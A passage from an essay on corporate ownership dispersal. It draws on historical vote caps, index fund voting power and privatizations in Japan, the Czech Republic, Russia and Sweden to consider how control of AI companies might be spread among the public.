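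In July 1791 the congressman Fisher Ames told Hamilton of complaints that Philadelphians had taken much of the stock of the first Bank of the United States and divided their shares to multiply their votes. (Holdsworth and Dewey print "notes", apparently a slip for "votes".) Buyers could subscribe for only thirty shares a day, and the whole issue sold out within two hours of opening, so anyone who wanted more had a reason from the start to subscribe under other people's names. The second Bank, founded in 1816, had the same maximum of thirty votes per shareholder. One of its directors in Baltimore, George Williams, registered 1,172 shares in 1,172 names and voted them all himself.

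Such limits gradually went out of use. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024) describes how American law moved during the nineteenth century from limiting large holders' votes to giving each share one vote. Evasion of the limits was probably one reason. Companies that needed a lot of capital also found it easier to raise if large investors got votes in proportion to their shares.

A limit can last longer if officials know who really owns the shares. When West Germany sold much of Volkswagen to small savers in the early 1960s, the law allowed no shareholder more than 20% of the votes. The limit lasted until the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 2007. Porsche had been buying shares while the case was pending, and by early 2009 it had more than half the votes. The Porsche and Piëch families control Volkswagen today.

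At AI companies, a limit on votes would have to cover groups as well as individuals. If no holder could cast more than 10% of SpaceX's votes, Musk could get a majority with only six trusts that voted as he wished. Under the same limit, Anthropic's founders wouldn't need trusts, because there are already seven of them. American securities law already requires people who agree to act together to report their large holdings as a group, so regulators have a model to copy. But they would find it hard to prove that the seven founders had agreed to vote together.

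### Index funds: millions of savers, three large voters

Index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market index, have spread ownership without compulsion. Tens of millions of people invest in large companies through them, often in a pension account. But the fund legally owns the shares, and the firm that manages it normally votes them.

Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together held about a fifth of the shares in the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They cast about a quarter of the votes, because they nearly always vote and many other shareholders don't. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that the three could cast about 40% within two decades. Each manager employed at most a few dozen people to decide how to vote at thousands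 of companies.

American fund managers would find tunnelling much harder than Czech managers did, because of American law, and their savers can leave at any time. But they have the same weak incentive to raise the value of the companies they invest in. A manager whose funds hold 10% of a company, and who charges 0.03% a year, earns an extra $300,000 a year by raising the company's value by $10 billion. Managers also want companies to hire them to run employee pension plans, so they have a reason not to annoy chief executives.

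Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street have all begun to let some savers choose how the shares held for them are voted. About 40,000 people took part in Vanguard's 2024 trial, a small fraction of those eligible. Given a list of voting policies, 43% picked Vanguard's own, 30% chose to follow each company's board, 24% chose to give more weight to environmental and social questions, and about 2% chose not to vote. BlackRock offered a similar choice to large institutions first, and clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible money accepted it.

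Few individual savers choose a policy for voting their shares. Suppose a manager holds 20% of a company, and the savers who choose a policy account for 2% of that stake. They would direct 0.4% of the company's votes. If 43% of them keep the manager's policy, only about 0.2% of the votes could change. People who chose a different policy usually relied on voting guidelines written by a proxy adviser, so part of the manager's influence moved to another firm.

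Savers who don't take part may still care. Many probably never noticed the offer, and some may trust their fund. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), by Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick, finds that Americans who own shares directly cast votes on only about a third of them, though people with more at stake vote more often. People have little reason to spend time on a vote that will almost certainly not change the result.

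At Meta or SpaceX, the founder can outvote all the index funds because his shares carry extra votes. The funds have influence at a company such as Microsoft, and they would have it at Meta and SpaceX too if a law abolished extra votes. Those who gained power from such a law would include a few fund managers who had not sought it.

### What made dispersal last

| Case | Who was supposed to gain | Who had most of the control later |
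|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Customers and competitors | The old shareholders, then professional managers over several decades |
| Japan | Employees and the public | Managers and banks |
| Czech vouchers | Nearly all adults | Investment funds, then other large owners |
| Russia | Citizens, especially employees | Managers, and bankers at some large companies |
| Sweden | Workers | The existing private owners |
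| Capped votes | Small shareholders | Large holders who could borrow names |
| Index funds | Savers | Fund managers |

Japan made the most lasting change to who held power, mainly because it took the families' shares, fortunes and jobs at the same time. At Standard Oil, Rockefeller kept his shares and his fortune. Past efforts have been much better at removing old owners than at creating many active new ones. A law ending super-voting shares could therefore have a lasting effect even if the public never became an effective shareholder.

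Share ownership stayed dispersed only briefly in Russia and postwar Japan, because people who needed money for food or rent sold shares whose value they couldn't judge. A ban on selling prevents this. Alaska's residents can't sell their right to future dividends from the state's fund, which has paid one every year since 1982. But the ban keeps only the income dispersed, because someone else votes the fund's shares on residents' behalf.

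Every case with millions of small owners produced such a representative, whether a fund manager, a union official or the company's own managers. It is therefore useful for reformers to ask how small owners could dismiss a representative who served them badly. Czech savers could hardly do so, because the funds were new, the law was weak and savers had little information. American savers can move their money, but they usually choose a fund for its low fees rather than how it votes. Elections for the board of a public wealth fund would be more direct, although Vanguard's experience suggests that turnout might be low. Its savers already own the company indirectly, through its funds, and this has not made them active.

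Dispersed ownership also needs political defenders. Alaskan politicians have reduced the dividend, but none has managed to abolish it, because every voter would notice. Sweden's funds lacked this protection. A fund that pays each American $1,000 a year would probably be safer than one that only holds votes, so reformers may need to pay dividends partly to protect the public's control.

### How AI companies differ

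Most of these changes took years to settle, while AI could transform the economy within a decade. The short timeline may help, because if the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next ten years, shares might only need to stay dispersed for that long. Individuals still owned more than half of Japan's shares ten years after the occupation began. But new shareholders are weakest at the beginning, before they have learned whom to trust, and Russian managers secured control of their companies within about two years.

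AI might also solve some of the new shareholders' problems. An AI assistant could read every company document and vote as its user wishes, at almost no cost, so a small shareholder would no longer need to spend an evening reading. But the best assistants would probably come from the companies holding the elections. If millions of shareholders asked Claude how to vote on Anthropic's directors, Anthropic would need to convince everyone that the answers were impartial.

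Employees were the natural choice as new owners in Japan, Russia and Sweden because companies had many of them and they were poorer than the old owners. AI developers employ far fewer people relative to their value, and many of them are already rich. A limit of 1% per buyer, as in Japan, would have let one Anthropic employee buy $20 billion of shares at the company's first-day value. Giving shares to employees would therefore spread ownership only slightly.

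The American and Swedish governments could also regulate the companies involved. Japan's occupiers faced defeated owners, and the Czech and Russian governments already owned the companies whose shares they gave away. Only Sweden tried to take control gradually from private owners who were rich, organized and free to campaign, and the owners defeated the plan. AI's early stakeholders have more money than Sweden's employers did, and they will probably be stronger if a government waits.

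AI also affects people far outside the countries where its shareholders live. The closest precedent for this is the East India Company, which by the 1760s governed tens of millions of people in Bengal. The company had no controlling shareholder, and its large holders had no more formal votes than its small ones. In 1766 and 1767 its shareholders twice voted to raise the dividend, the second time against the directors' advice. A famine in 1769 and 1770 then killed millions of people in Bengal by most estimates, while the company kept collecting land taxes. Parliament limited the dividend in 1767 and began to supervise the government of Bengal in 1773, but people in Bengal could not vote for Parliament either.
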